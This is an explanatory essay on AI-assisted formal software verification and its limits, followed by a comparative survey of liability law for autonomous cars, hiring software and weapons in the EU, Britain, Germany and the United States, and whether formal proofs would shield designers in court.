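Until recently, the cost of writing proofs kept most software makers from trying. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The total length of the proofs, given in the title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), is about 900 times that of the seL4 proof.

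The libraries came from a Google project that tests open-source software by *fuzzing*, feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software automatically turned these tests into formal specifications. The proof covers every input up to 64 megabytes, including those a fuzz test never tries. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text.

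EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that cover 239 specified entry points into the libraries and rely on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The proofs concern the compiled code, so a bug in the compiler cannot undermine them. They do not cover the same library compiled for another kind of processor, because that is different code.

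The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years overstates how much less work proofs now take, because the seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is much more than proving that it will not crash. But proofs do take less work now, even in difficult mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) reported that Claude, working largely on its own, had written a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had been working towards one for years.

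### Why the specifications do not improve by themselves

Specifying the fuzz tests took almost no work, because everybody agrees that a library should not crash. For other properties, someone has to decide what the program should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in making this claim, but independent evidence supports it.

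Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced a published method in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On a standard set of programming exercises, the verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. But 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be, so the verifier had checked only things like whether they would finish running. Only 1.9 per cent had a condition that referred to a separately defined specification. That figure is low partly because the method used examples without such conditions, and a condition written directly into the program can be perfectly good. Still, a buyer told only that 99 per cent of the programs were "verified" would get the wrong idea of what had been checked.

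Even when a specification is required, it may be too weak to rule out a wrong program. In an example from Vempaty and colleagues, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification demands only that the result be at least zero. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets this specification. Their system always writes a separate specification and proves that the program meets it, yet its verified programs failed hidden tests in 11 to 15 per cent of cases on two benchmarks. The same language model wrote both the specifications and the programs, so a misreading of the task could easily have affected both. De Millo and colleagues had this problem in mind when they asked for the specification and the program to be independent.

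People make these mistakes too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) examined a benchmark of 161 short programming problems with human-written specifications. Using AI agents, they found arguable errors in 80 of the specifications, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. The agents wrote programs and proved them correct for up to 92.3 per cent of the problems with sound specifications. So for this kind of exercise, writing a correct specification had become a bigger obstacle than proving that a program meets it.

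The agents found many of those errors while trying to construct proofs, so fast verification indirectly helps with specifications. A designer who can get a proof in minutes can try ten versions of a rule and look at what each one allows. But the agents could recognise an error only by comparing the specification with something else, such as the English description or a worked example. This is harder for many ethical rules because people disagree about the examples as well.

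Some rules are also awkward to express in the tools that engineers use. TLA+, a popular specification language, describes one run of a system at a time. Individual fairness compares two runs, one for each applicant, so an ordinary TLA+ formula cannot express it. The verifier has to model two copies of the system together, as Fairify does with neural networks. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026) welcomes the enthusiasm for AI-assisted verification but points out that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". An AI system could probably write the two-copy model, but someone would first have to choose individual fairness as the rule.

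Even a careful description can have more than one valid reading. For 13 of the problems that Sosso and colleagues examined, the English text allowed a valid reading that differed from the reference specification. These were short exercises with no moral content, and an agent could prove a program correct under either reading. The legal test in war of whether civilian harm would be "excessive" leaves far more room for disagreement. Making proofs easier to produce would only make it quicker to verify a weapon against whichever reading its designer had picked.

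## Who is liable today when an autonomous system does harm?

Most countries have no single law on harm done by autonomous systems, so a victim has to use whichever older law fits. Some of these laws require the victim to show that somebody was at fault, others require only that a product was defective, and a few make a person or firm pay even without fault or a defect. The table gives the main rules as of December 2026.

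| Harm | Who is liable | What liability turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Injury by a product, EU | Manufacturer | Defect |
| Car crash, Britain | Insurer, once the government has authorised the car as self-driving | Neither |
| Car crash, Germany | Keeper of the car | Neither |
| Car crash, United States | Driver; manufacturer | Fault for the driver; defect or fault for the manufacturer |
| Biased screening | Employer or lender, sometimes the software supplier | Intent, or an unjustified effect on a group |
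| Unlawful attack in war | State | Breach of the law of war |
| War crime | Commander or other individual | Fault |

### Defective products in the European Union

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) classes software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Lawyers had disagreed about this under the EU's first product liability directive, from 1985. The new directive also classes the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. If the system is defective and injures somebody, the manufacturer has to pay, however careful it was.

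The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text applied them to products marketed after 9 December, but the old rules covered only products marketed before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May. A car sold in November 2026 stays under the old rules, possibly for years. But a software update that substantially changes a product counts as making a new product available on the day of the update, so a big enough update would probably bring an older car under the new rules.

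A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider whether it can go on learning, how other connected products may affect it, and how people will foreseeably use it, including when their concentration lapses. A manufacturer that designs a machine capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. However, a car is not defective merely because a later model would have braked sooner.

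The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for professional purposes, and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination by itself, so a loan applicant rejected because of discrimination cannot claim under it.

The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but she gets more help than before. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, in a form she can understand, even if somebody has to compile new documents for the purpose. The judge can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who sees a document. The court must also presume that the product was defective if:

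- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, which includes lacking a log that the law requires;
- the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

If the defect is established and typically causes that kind of damage, the court also presumes the causal link. Where the technology is complex and the victim would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the link, even after disclosure, she only has to show that it is likely for the court to presume it. She does not have to explain how an AI system works to show why proof is so difficult. The manufacturer may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

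In the earlier example, an uncrewed aircraft injured a walker in a field that its software had recorded as empty. If the aircraft had come onto the market under the new rules, she would have to show that it was less safe than people may expect, but not that the designer or the sensor supplier was careless. If the court accepted that proving the defect was too difficult, she would only have to show that the aircraft was probably defective. The operator might also have flown at dusk when the manual specified daylight. If a defect contributed to the accident, the operator's mistake would not reduce what the manufacturer owed her, although the manufacturer might recover a share from the operator under national law. Only her own carelessness, or that of somebody she is responsible for, could reduce her compensation. If the aircraft was not defective and the dusk flight alone caused the accident,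 she would have no claim under the directive and would have to sue the operator under national law.

An operator can also become liable as a manufacturer. This happens, for example, if a delivery company substantially modifies its aircraft's software without the original manufacturer's consent and puts the aircraft back into service. The company can avoid this liability only by proving that the defect lay in a part that the modification did not affect.

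Volunteers who publish free software outside any business are exempt, but this exemption does not cover a manufacturer that builds their software into a commercial product. A carmaker would therefore be liable for a bug in an open-source library even if an unpaid programmer wrote it. A small software firm that sells a component to the carmaker may agree with it that the firm will not have to reimburse the carmaker, but neither can use a contract to reduce what it owes the victim.

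### Updates and undiscoverable defects

Manufacturers are normally not liable if the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. They cannot use this defence if the defect was caused by software, updates or missing safety updates within their control, and a manufacturer that can still send updates to a product counts as controlling it. The directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, but a manufacturer may be liable for a crash if the car became unsafe because it lacked one. The manufacturer is not liable if the owner did not install an update it supplied that would have fixed the problem.

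A manufacturer may also raise the *development risk defence*, arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a firm cannot rely on its own engineers' ignorance of the problem. If the manufacturer still controls the product, the relevant knowledge includes what became available after launch. As verification gets easier, the defence may cover fewer software defects.

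The directive mostly forbids countries from setting stricter or more lenient rules, but this defence is an exception. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's late-summer survey, Finland will keep its long-standing refusal to allow the defence, and Germany will allow it except for genetic engineering. The firm also notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals set a lower bar than "excessive difficulties" for the presumption about complex technology. A court may have to decide whether the directive permits the lower bar.

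### Late laws and a withdrawn proposal

An EU directive sets out what national laws must achieve, and each country must then pass its own law, in this case by 9 December 2026. When Reed Smith published its survey, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed theirs. Twelve countries had draft laws and seven had taken first steps. The firm found no progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

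Germany has since passed its law. The Bundestag voted for it on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). In Austria, consultation on a ministry draft ended on 12 November, but the government had not sent parliament a bill by 4 December. Nicolas (2026) expects in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the practical effect will become clear only with the first judgments, since courts will have to work out when a software error justifies compensation.

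Delay matters to victims because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Courts have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, and a victim who is left without compensation may be able to claim it from the state that missed the deadline. Both routes are slower and less certain than suing under a national law that implements the directive.

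The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally withdrew it that October. The withdrawal mostly affects claims against operators. A victim of a defective robot can use the new presumptions against its manufacturer, but a victim who claims that a warehouse carelessly used a robot with no defect has to rely on ordinary national law.

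### Britain: the insurer pays first

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, lets the government authorise a car as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a human controlling or monitoring it. The Act requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised car must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually its manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The regulator can fine this entity or suspend the authorisation. Hiding safety information from the regulator is a crime, with heavier penalties if someone then dies or is seriously injured.

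The person in the driving seat becomes the *user in charge* and, while the car drives itself, cannot be guilty of an offence that arises from the way it drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. The immunity ends if the car asks the person to take over and the allotted time runs out. It does not cover duties unrelated to driving, such as having insurance. Some cars will have no user in charge, and a licensed operator will have to oversee their journeys.

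This immunity concerns prosecution, while compensation comes under an older statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an authorised car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer has to pay the victims, who may include the user in charge. They do not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. Those questions come up when the insurer tries to recover the money from whoever was legally to blame, such as the manufacturer, and both companies can afford experts. The insurer may refuse to pay an owner who altered the software against the terms of the policy or failed to install an update they knew was critical to safety.

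The government has been aiming to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of driverless taxis and buses beforehand. Until a car is authorised, anyone it harms cannot claim under the 2018 Act and must rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law. The new EU directive does not apply in Britain, and it is still unclear whether software alone is a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

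### Germany: the keeper pays

In Germany the *keeper* of a car, usually the registered owner, pays for injuries that happen while it is in operation. This rule is much older than self-driving cars but already covers them. Section 7 of the Road Traffic Act makes an exception only for force majeure, roughly an extraordinary outside event that nobody could have prevented, so a faulty sensor does not excuse the keeper.

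It also covers a child who runs out from behind a parked vehicle faster than Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) allows for. The car is not responsible under RSS, but the keeper would still have to compensate the child. German law does not hold children under ten responsible for their part in an accident with a car, so the child's carelessness would not normally reduce the payment.

The driver is also liable unless he proves that he was not at fault. A driver who had switched on an approved automated system as the manufacturer intended, and stayed ready to take over, would have a good chance of proving this. Since 2021, German law has also allowed driverless cars in approved areas. These cars need a *technical supervisor*, who can remotely approve a manoeuvre or switch the car off. The supervisor is liable for carelessness in that job.

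The keeper's strict liability for death and injury is normally capped at 5 million euros per accident, but parliament doubled the cap to 10 million for accidents that automated driving causes. The keeper is also not strictly liable to the driver, so a driver hurt while the car was steering itself has to claim against the manufacturer.

The keeper's insurer can also take over the victim's claim against the manufacturer under the product liability act. The old act capped the manufacturer's total liability for injuries at 85 million euros, but the new directive forbids such caps. The Civil Code provides a second claim, for negligence. Since the Federal Court of Justice decided a case about contaminated chicken vaccine in 1968, courts have generally presumed that the manufacturer was at fault once the victim has proved the defect, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

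### The United States: the Autopilot verdict

American victims mostly rely on state law. They can sue a driver or manufacturer for negligence, or sue the manufacturer over a defective product, which in many states does not require proving carelessness. States use two main tests for a defective design. Under one, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the other, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm at acceptable cost, which makes the claim similar to one for negligence. Meeting federal safety standards for cars does not by itself protect a manufacturer from either kind of claim.

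The most important case so far concerns Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to look for his phone. According to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), the car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

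McGee admitted that he had been careless. He had his foot on the accelerator, which stopped the car from braking by itself. The victims argued that Tesla was liable too, because it let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami accepted claims of defective design and failure to warn. It put 33 per cent of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

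The case went to a federal appeals court. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, the limit they believe Florida law sets. With compensation of $43 million, that would reduce the punitive damages to about $129 million and the total to about $172 million. The attorneys general argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. A bill in the Florida Senate would have limited the liability of companies that make such systems, but it died in committee in March 2026.

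The verdict shows that a jury may hold a designer responsible for drivers' foreseeable misuse of a system, even when the driver has admitted fault. It offers little guidance on cars that do not need supervision. The outcome would also differ in Europe. Under the new directive, if the car were found defective, Tesla would have to compensate the victims in full despite McGee's fault, and then try to recover McGee's share. But German courts, for example, do not award punitive damages.

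Criminal liability has so far fallen on the human in the car. After an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking away from the road. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

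California has started to close some gaps by statute. Since July 2026, police there can issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Another California law, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, such as that they took reasonable care or that someone else was to blame.

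### Employers, lenders and their software suppliers

People who lose a job or a loan can also sue under discrimination law. In the United States, applicants have to prove intent for disparate treatment but not for disparate impact. If they show in a disparate impact case that a screening practice puts their group at a significant disadvantage, the employer has to justify the practice as necessary for the job. Even if the employer does so, applicants can win by showing that it refused an equally good method that would have done less harm. Intent does affect the remedy, since people who win a race or sex case for disparate impact can get lost pay but not damages for distress.

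Buying the software from another company does not protect the employer. It is harder to say whether the supplier is liable too, and the leading test case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court in San Francisco. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. He says that one rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

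In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an *employment agency*, because it does not find workers for employers. But she allowed the claim that it was the employers' *agent*. According to Mobley, employers had handed over part of a traditional hiring decision to the software, which recommended some candidates and rejected others. A supplier of spreadsheets would not become an agent merely because an employer used one to sort applicants. In May 2025 she let applicants aged forty and over join the age discrimination claim if Workday's software had denied them a recommendation at any time since September 2020. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. Employers can answer age claims somewhat more easily, because they need only show that the practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age.

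Lenders have similar duties under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending and requires a lender to give specific reasons when it refuses credit. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop giving priority to disparate impact, and the consumer finance regulator has moved to remove it from the lending rules. Private employment claims such as Mobley's do not depend on those agencies. California's regulations of October 2025, by contrast, make an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, relevant to a discrimination claim.

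In the EU, an employer accused of discrimination cannot defend itself by proving that it was not at fault. The Court of Justice decided this in 1990, in the case of a Dutch woman whom a training centre had refused to hire because she was pregnant. If an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none or, if it applied a rule that was neutral on its face, that the rule was justified. These laws are aimed mainly at employers and service providers, not their suppliers. Data protection law can also cover suppliers. In 2023 the court held that the German credit-scoring agency SCHUFA was itself making an automated decision about a person if the lender relied heavily on its score. Such decisions are lawful only under certain conditions, and a firm that breaks the rules may owe compensation unless it proves that it was not responsible for the damage.

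### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act adds duties that apply before any harm happens. It classifies software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness as *high-risk*. The *provider*, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must manage its risks, check the training data for bias, keep technical documents and design the system so that people can oversee it. The *deployer*, which uses the system at work, must follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system. Many lenders must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using such a system. A deployer that puts its own name on the system or modifies it substantially takes on the provider's duties.

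These duties were set to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025.

Regulators can fine a firm that breaks the high-risk rules up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not give victims a right to compensation, but a breach may help someone physically injured by a high-risk system, because a product that breaks a mandatory safety rule is presumed defective under the product liability directive. Until the postponed rules apply, victims cannot rely on such a breach, so the delay weakens the liability rules as well as the regulation.

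### States and commanders

The AI Act does not cover military systems, and victims of an autonomous weapon will usually find it harder to get compensation than victims of a car. A state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and Article 91 of Additional Protocol I requires it to pay compensation for violations of the law of war where the case demands it. The state cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that a machine chose the target, since its own forces used the machine. But the victim has to establish a breach, and not every civilian death is one. Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the rule of distinction when its forces take all feasible precautions and a weapon still hits civilians by mistake. The claim also usually belongs to the victim's government rather than the victim, and courts in one country generally refuse to hear claims about what another country's forces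 did in war.

In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, mistook Iran Air flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. Relatives sued the United States and the companies that had built Aegis. An American appeals court rejected both sets of claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), since federal law bars claims that arise from combat and the court thought that suits against the weapon's makers would undermine this rule. Iran brought a separate case before the International Court of Justice. The United States settled it in 1996 without accepting legal liability, and the settlement included $61.8 million for the victims' families.

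Individuals are criminally responsible only if they were at fault. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a town to kill civilians commits a war crime, as with any other weapon. A commander who only knew that the weapon might hit civilians is much harder to convict, because the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and its judges have held that accepting a risk is not enough.

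*Command responsibility* has a lower threshold. Under Article 28 of that statute, a military commander is guilty if he knew or should have known that his forces were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. But the rule was designed for commanders of people. It applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and a machine cannot commit one because it has no intent. If a weapon attacks a bus and no soldier meant it to, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. This is one version of what philosophers call the responsibility gap.

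### The companies that build weapons

American law protects military suppliers even outside combat. The leading case, *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), concerned a Marine helicopter that crashed into the sea off Virginia. The co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that the manufacturer of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if:

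1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the manufacturer warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The court reasoned that the choice of design belongs to the government, which has to weigh safety against military needs. The government is immune from claims about such choices, and if manufacturers had to pay, they would raise their prices to cover the cost.

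If the government only asks for an autonomous weapon that respects the law of war and leaves the details to the company, it has hardly approved a precise specification, as the first condition requires. The second condition resembles what a verifier checks, although a court would look at the weapon and not only at a model of it. The third discourages companies from staying silent about known dangers, because a company that knows its software confuses buses with troop carriers loses the defence unless it tells the government or the government already knows.

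The defence does not protect a company that departs from what the government approved. In *Hencely v. Fluor* (2026), a soldier sued the contractor Fluor over a suicide bombing carried out by a subcontractor's employee at an American base in Afghanistan. He alleged that Fluor had failed to supervise the bomber as the military required. The Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the alleged conduct.

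## Would a proof protect the designer?

Courts have little experience with formal proofs about software, but manufacturers have long defended their products by showing that they met a technical standard. Courts would probably treat a proof that a car or a screening program follows its rules in the same way, as one piece of evidence among several. Its value would depend on who wrote the rules and on what the victim has to establish.

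### Evidence of care

*Private standards* are technical rules that companies follow voluntarily. Committees of experts from industry, universities and government write them for bodies such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). In *Swords and Shields*, Marchant (2025) draws on decades of American injury cases to argue that conforming to such standards should partly protect makers of self-driving cars from liability, and that failing to conform should partly support claims by people their cars injure. He chairs an IEEE committee on AI governance, so he has some stake in the value of standards, but the cases he cites support his account of how courts already use them.

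In most states, a manufacturer can tell the jury that it followed the relevant standard, and the jury may take this as a sign of reasonable care. Victims can use the same standard against a manufacturer that ignored it. In 2011, a federal court in New Jersey let a claim about a staircase continue because the stairs did not meet a voluntary standard, and a jury could conclude from this that they were unsafe. Following or ignoring a standard does not automatically decide the case. Judges give more weight to standards that a recognised body wrote for safety purposes and that the whole industry accepts, and they may exclude a standard that does not address the risk that led to the injury.

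Part of this reasoning carries over to proofs. A standard carries weight because many people other than the defendant agreed to it, whereas a designer may write its own specification. Suppose a manufacturer proves that its car always stays at least 20 metres behind the car in front at 108 km/h. The proof may be flawless, but the minimum distance under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is about 70 metres at that speed with the example values given earlier, so the victim's lawyer could use the proof as evidence against the manufacturer. The rule about relevant risks would also apply, so a proof about following distance would not help a manufacturer whose car has hit a pedestrian.

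Proofs are easier to check than ordinary evidence of conformity. Marchant worries that judges and jurors will struggle to tell whether a car meets a complicated standard, and when he wrote, nobody offered independent certification for the self-driving standards. If a standard is precise enough to formalise, an expert for either side can run the proof through a checker and get the same answer. The expert would still have to explain whether the model matches the car. A proof would therefore protect a designer best if it showed that the product follows a rule somebody else wrote.

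Some suitable standards exist. IEEE 2846 sets out the minimum assumptions about other road users' foreseeable behavior that the designers of a safety model must consider. UL 4600 requires a written safety case but leaves the engineering method open, so a proof could form part of it. Yet Marchant found that no maker of self-driving cars had publicly committed to any of the main safety standards, although experts from car companies had helped to write them. He hopes a partial shield would persuade makers to commit.

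In the United States, a proof may help the designer most against punitive damages, which made up most of the award against Tesla in the Autopilot case. To win them, a victim generally has to show something like reckless disregard for safety. Courts in several states treat conformity to industry standards as strong evidence against this, and a company that had paid for a serious verification effort could make a similar argument. The argument fails if the company knew about a remaining danger. In 2001, a rear-end collision in Tennessee made the front seat of a Chrysler minivan collapse backwards, killing a baby in the seat behind. Such seats were common in the industry, but the state's supreme court still allowed more than $13 million in punitive damages because there was evidence that the company had known of the risk.

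### Fault by formal procedure

Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, would use a proof for more than persuading a jury. They propose that investigators could settle liability "according to a formal logic" if a driverless car's software has been formally verified. They do not yet see how to do this for cars tested only on samples of traffic situations. A verified car has explicit rules for every situation in its model, so investigators can replay the recorded data and check whether the car followed them.

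Such a procedure might ask three questions in order:

1. Could the car still have avoided the crash when the danger appeared?
2. If so, did it follow its verified rules?
3. If it did, which assumption failed, and who was responsible for that assumption?

Zhao and colleagues focus on whether a crash was avoidable. A car that switches too early from avoiding a crash to softening it will prepare for an impact it could have escaped, while switching too late leaves less time to soften the impact. They read section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act as making the car's control system liable if it fails to distinguish avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones. But that section only sets technical requirements, and German law normally makes the keeper pay even for an unavoidable crash.

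Whether a crash counts as avoidable also depends on how far back the analysis begins. Suppose a child steps into the road outside a school, 12 metres ahead of a car that responds within 0.3 seconds and then brakes at 8 m/s². At 50 km/h the car needs about 16 metres to stop, so a procedure that starts when the child appears will find the crash unavoidable. At 30 km/h it would have needed about 7 metres. A court would want to know why the car was travelling at 50 km/h past a school, but the procedure leaves this out because the speed was set before the child appeared.

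Hasuo makes a similar claim for RSS. He argues that a car that keeps to the RSS principles bears no responsibility for a crash, and he presents this as an answer to manufacturers' fear of unpredictable liability. The claim rests on a theorem that no collision happens if everybody follows the rules. The theorem implies that somebody broke a rule if there was a collision, but those who kept the rules may still have failed to take reasonable care, because the rules may be too lax. Hasuo acknowledges part of this gap. He proves mathematically that his example rule prevents collisions, but he argues only informally that a car following it acts responsibly, because the five principles are written in ordinary English.

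A judge in a negligence case would therefore ask whether the rule and its numbers were reasonable. If the manufacturer assumed that the car in front would never brake harder than 8 m/s², the victim could call an expert to testify that many cars can. The proof would not help the manufacturer rebut that testimony, because the 8 m/s² limit is one of its assumptions.

The best reply is that regulators could choose the numbers, as the inventors of RSS suggested. This would help the manufacturer, but it would give complete protection only if the regulator's decision ruled out any other choice. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued because her car had no airbag. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim five to four because the transport department had deliberately let manufacturers choose between several kinds of restraint. A federal rule that deliberately fixed the braking assumption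 might protect manufacturers in the same way, but an ordinary minimum standard usually leaves the victim free to argue that a careful company would have done more.

The EU's product liability directive makes a similar distinction. A manufacturer is not liable if the defect resulted from compliance with a legal requirement. If the law required designers to assume braking of *at least* 8 m/s², a manufacturer could have chosen 10, so it would probably have no such defence. If the law required exactly 8, the defence could succeed, but no manufacturer would be allowed to use a more cautious value. Regulators who want to let manufacturers exceed the minimum therefore also have to leave them open to lawsuits.

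### When care is no defence

Strict liability does not depend on the designer's care, so a manufacturer could verify everything that anyone knows how to verify and still have to pay for a defect. But a proof may be relevant to whether there was a defect at all.

American courts disagree about when to admit evidence of conformity in these cases. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), a man had fallen through the platform of a scaffold, and the manufacturer wanted to show that the scaffold met industry standards. Pennsylvania's supreme court excluded this evidence because it concerned the manufacturer's conduct rather than the product. In a 2018 case about a Toyota pickup without electronic stability control, California's supreme court held that a jury could hear about industry practice if it helped to show whether the design balanced risks and benefits sensibly. Pennsylvania courts might be more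 willing to admit a proof than a certificate, because a proof describes how a product behaves, but the manufacturer would have to show that the product matches the model. Even then, the manufacturer could not use the proof to argue that it had been careful.

If the victim has to point to a better design, both sides could use formal tools. Her expert might model a planner that slows down near parked vans and prove that it would have avoided the crash. The manufacturer's expert might then search the same model for a situation where the slower car causes a different crash. According to the text on congress.wiki, the AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would require claimants to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided an AI product's foreseeable risks, unless the product's design is manifestly unreasonable.

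A proof about one component gives the manufacturer of the whole car limited protection. Suppose the proof shows that the planner always brakes for a pedestrian the sensors report, but the car hits a pedestrian anyway. Investigators will then examine the sensors. If the sensors were defective, so was the car, and its manufacturer still has to pay the victim. The proof helps later, when the manufacturer tries to recover the money from the sensor supplier.

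Advertising a proof can even make a liability claim easier to win. The EU's test for a defect and one of the American tests depend on the safety that people may expect, and EU courts consider how the manufacturer presented the product. Buyers of a car "mathematically proved safe" are unlikely to expect it to hit anything, whatever assumptions are listed. Marchant mentions a related effect, *betrayal aversion*, in which jurors are especially harsh on products that are sold as improving safety but then hurt somebody.

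A designer might also use a proof to support the development risk defence, which protects manufacturers from liability for defects that nobody could have discovered. The designer could show that it searched every case in the best available model and found no fault. But if the victim's expert can find the fault by running a standard tool on the same code for an afternoon, the defect was probably discoverable. Finding it before the crash would have been harder, because the expert knows from the crash which property to check. A court would have to ask whether anybody could have thought of that property beforehand, and a dated list of the properties the designer checked would help it decide.

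### The specification as evidence against the designer

To get a proof, a designer has to write down which harms it foresaw and how it ranked them. A victim's lawyer may later use that list as evidence against the designer.

If the low-fuel aircraft, whose program scores different wrongs, comes down on a road and injures a motorist, the family's lawyer will not need to prove that the designers foresaw emergency landings on roads, because the program includes that option with a score of 4. In other software, a missing rule may be more damaging to the designers than an included one. If a car's specification covers pedestrians on crossings but not people who cross elsewhere, it shows that the designers thought about pedestrians and overlooked an obvious group.

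Assumptions can hurt the designer too. An engineer who writes "the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s²" may have a memo in the same folder noting that some cars reach 10. The company would then appear to have known of a remaining risk. According to Marchant, American courts have awarded punitive damages against companies that met standards when they failed to warn about or remedy such a risk, and when they resisted safer designs for purely economic reasons.

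Written trade-offs look worst when one side is money. In 1981, a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto and criticised Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". Every designer must accept some risk to keep a product affordable, and a specification that ranks harms makes that trade-off explicit. A rule that ranks human life above the timetable should not embarrass the designer. But one of the planners described earlier could give the same score to hitting a person and hitting a parked van, which would be very hard to explain to a jury.

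Designers who write less down in response face other legal risks. If a crash happens because a supplier's sensor fell short of its stated accuracy, a designer who never wrote down that assumption has no record to cite. Under the EU's disclosure rules, missing documents can lead a court to presume a defect. Regulators also increasingly require the documents. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, note that international rules require a safety argument before a self-driving car can get type approval. They consider that producing one has become the state of the art, which lowers the legal risk of a provable defect.

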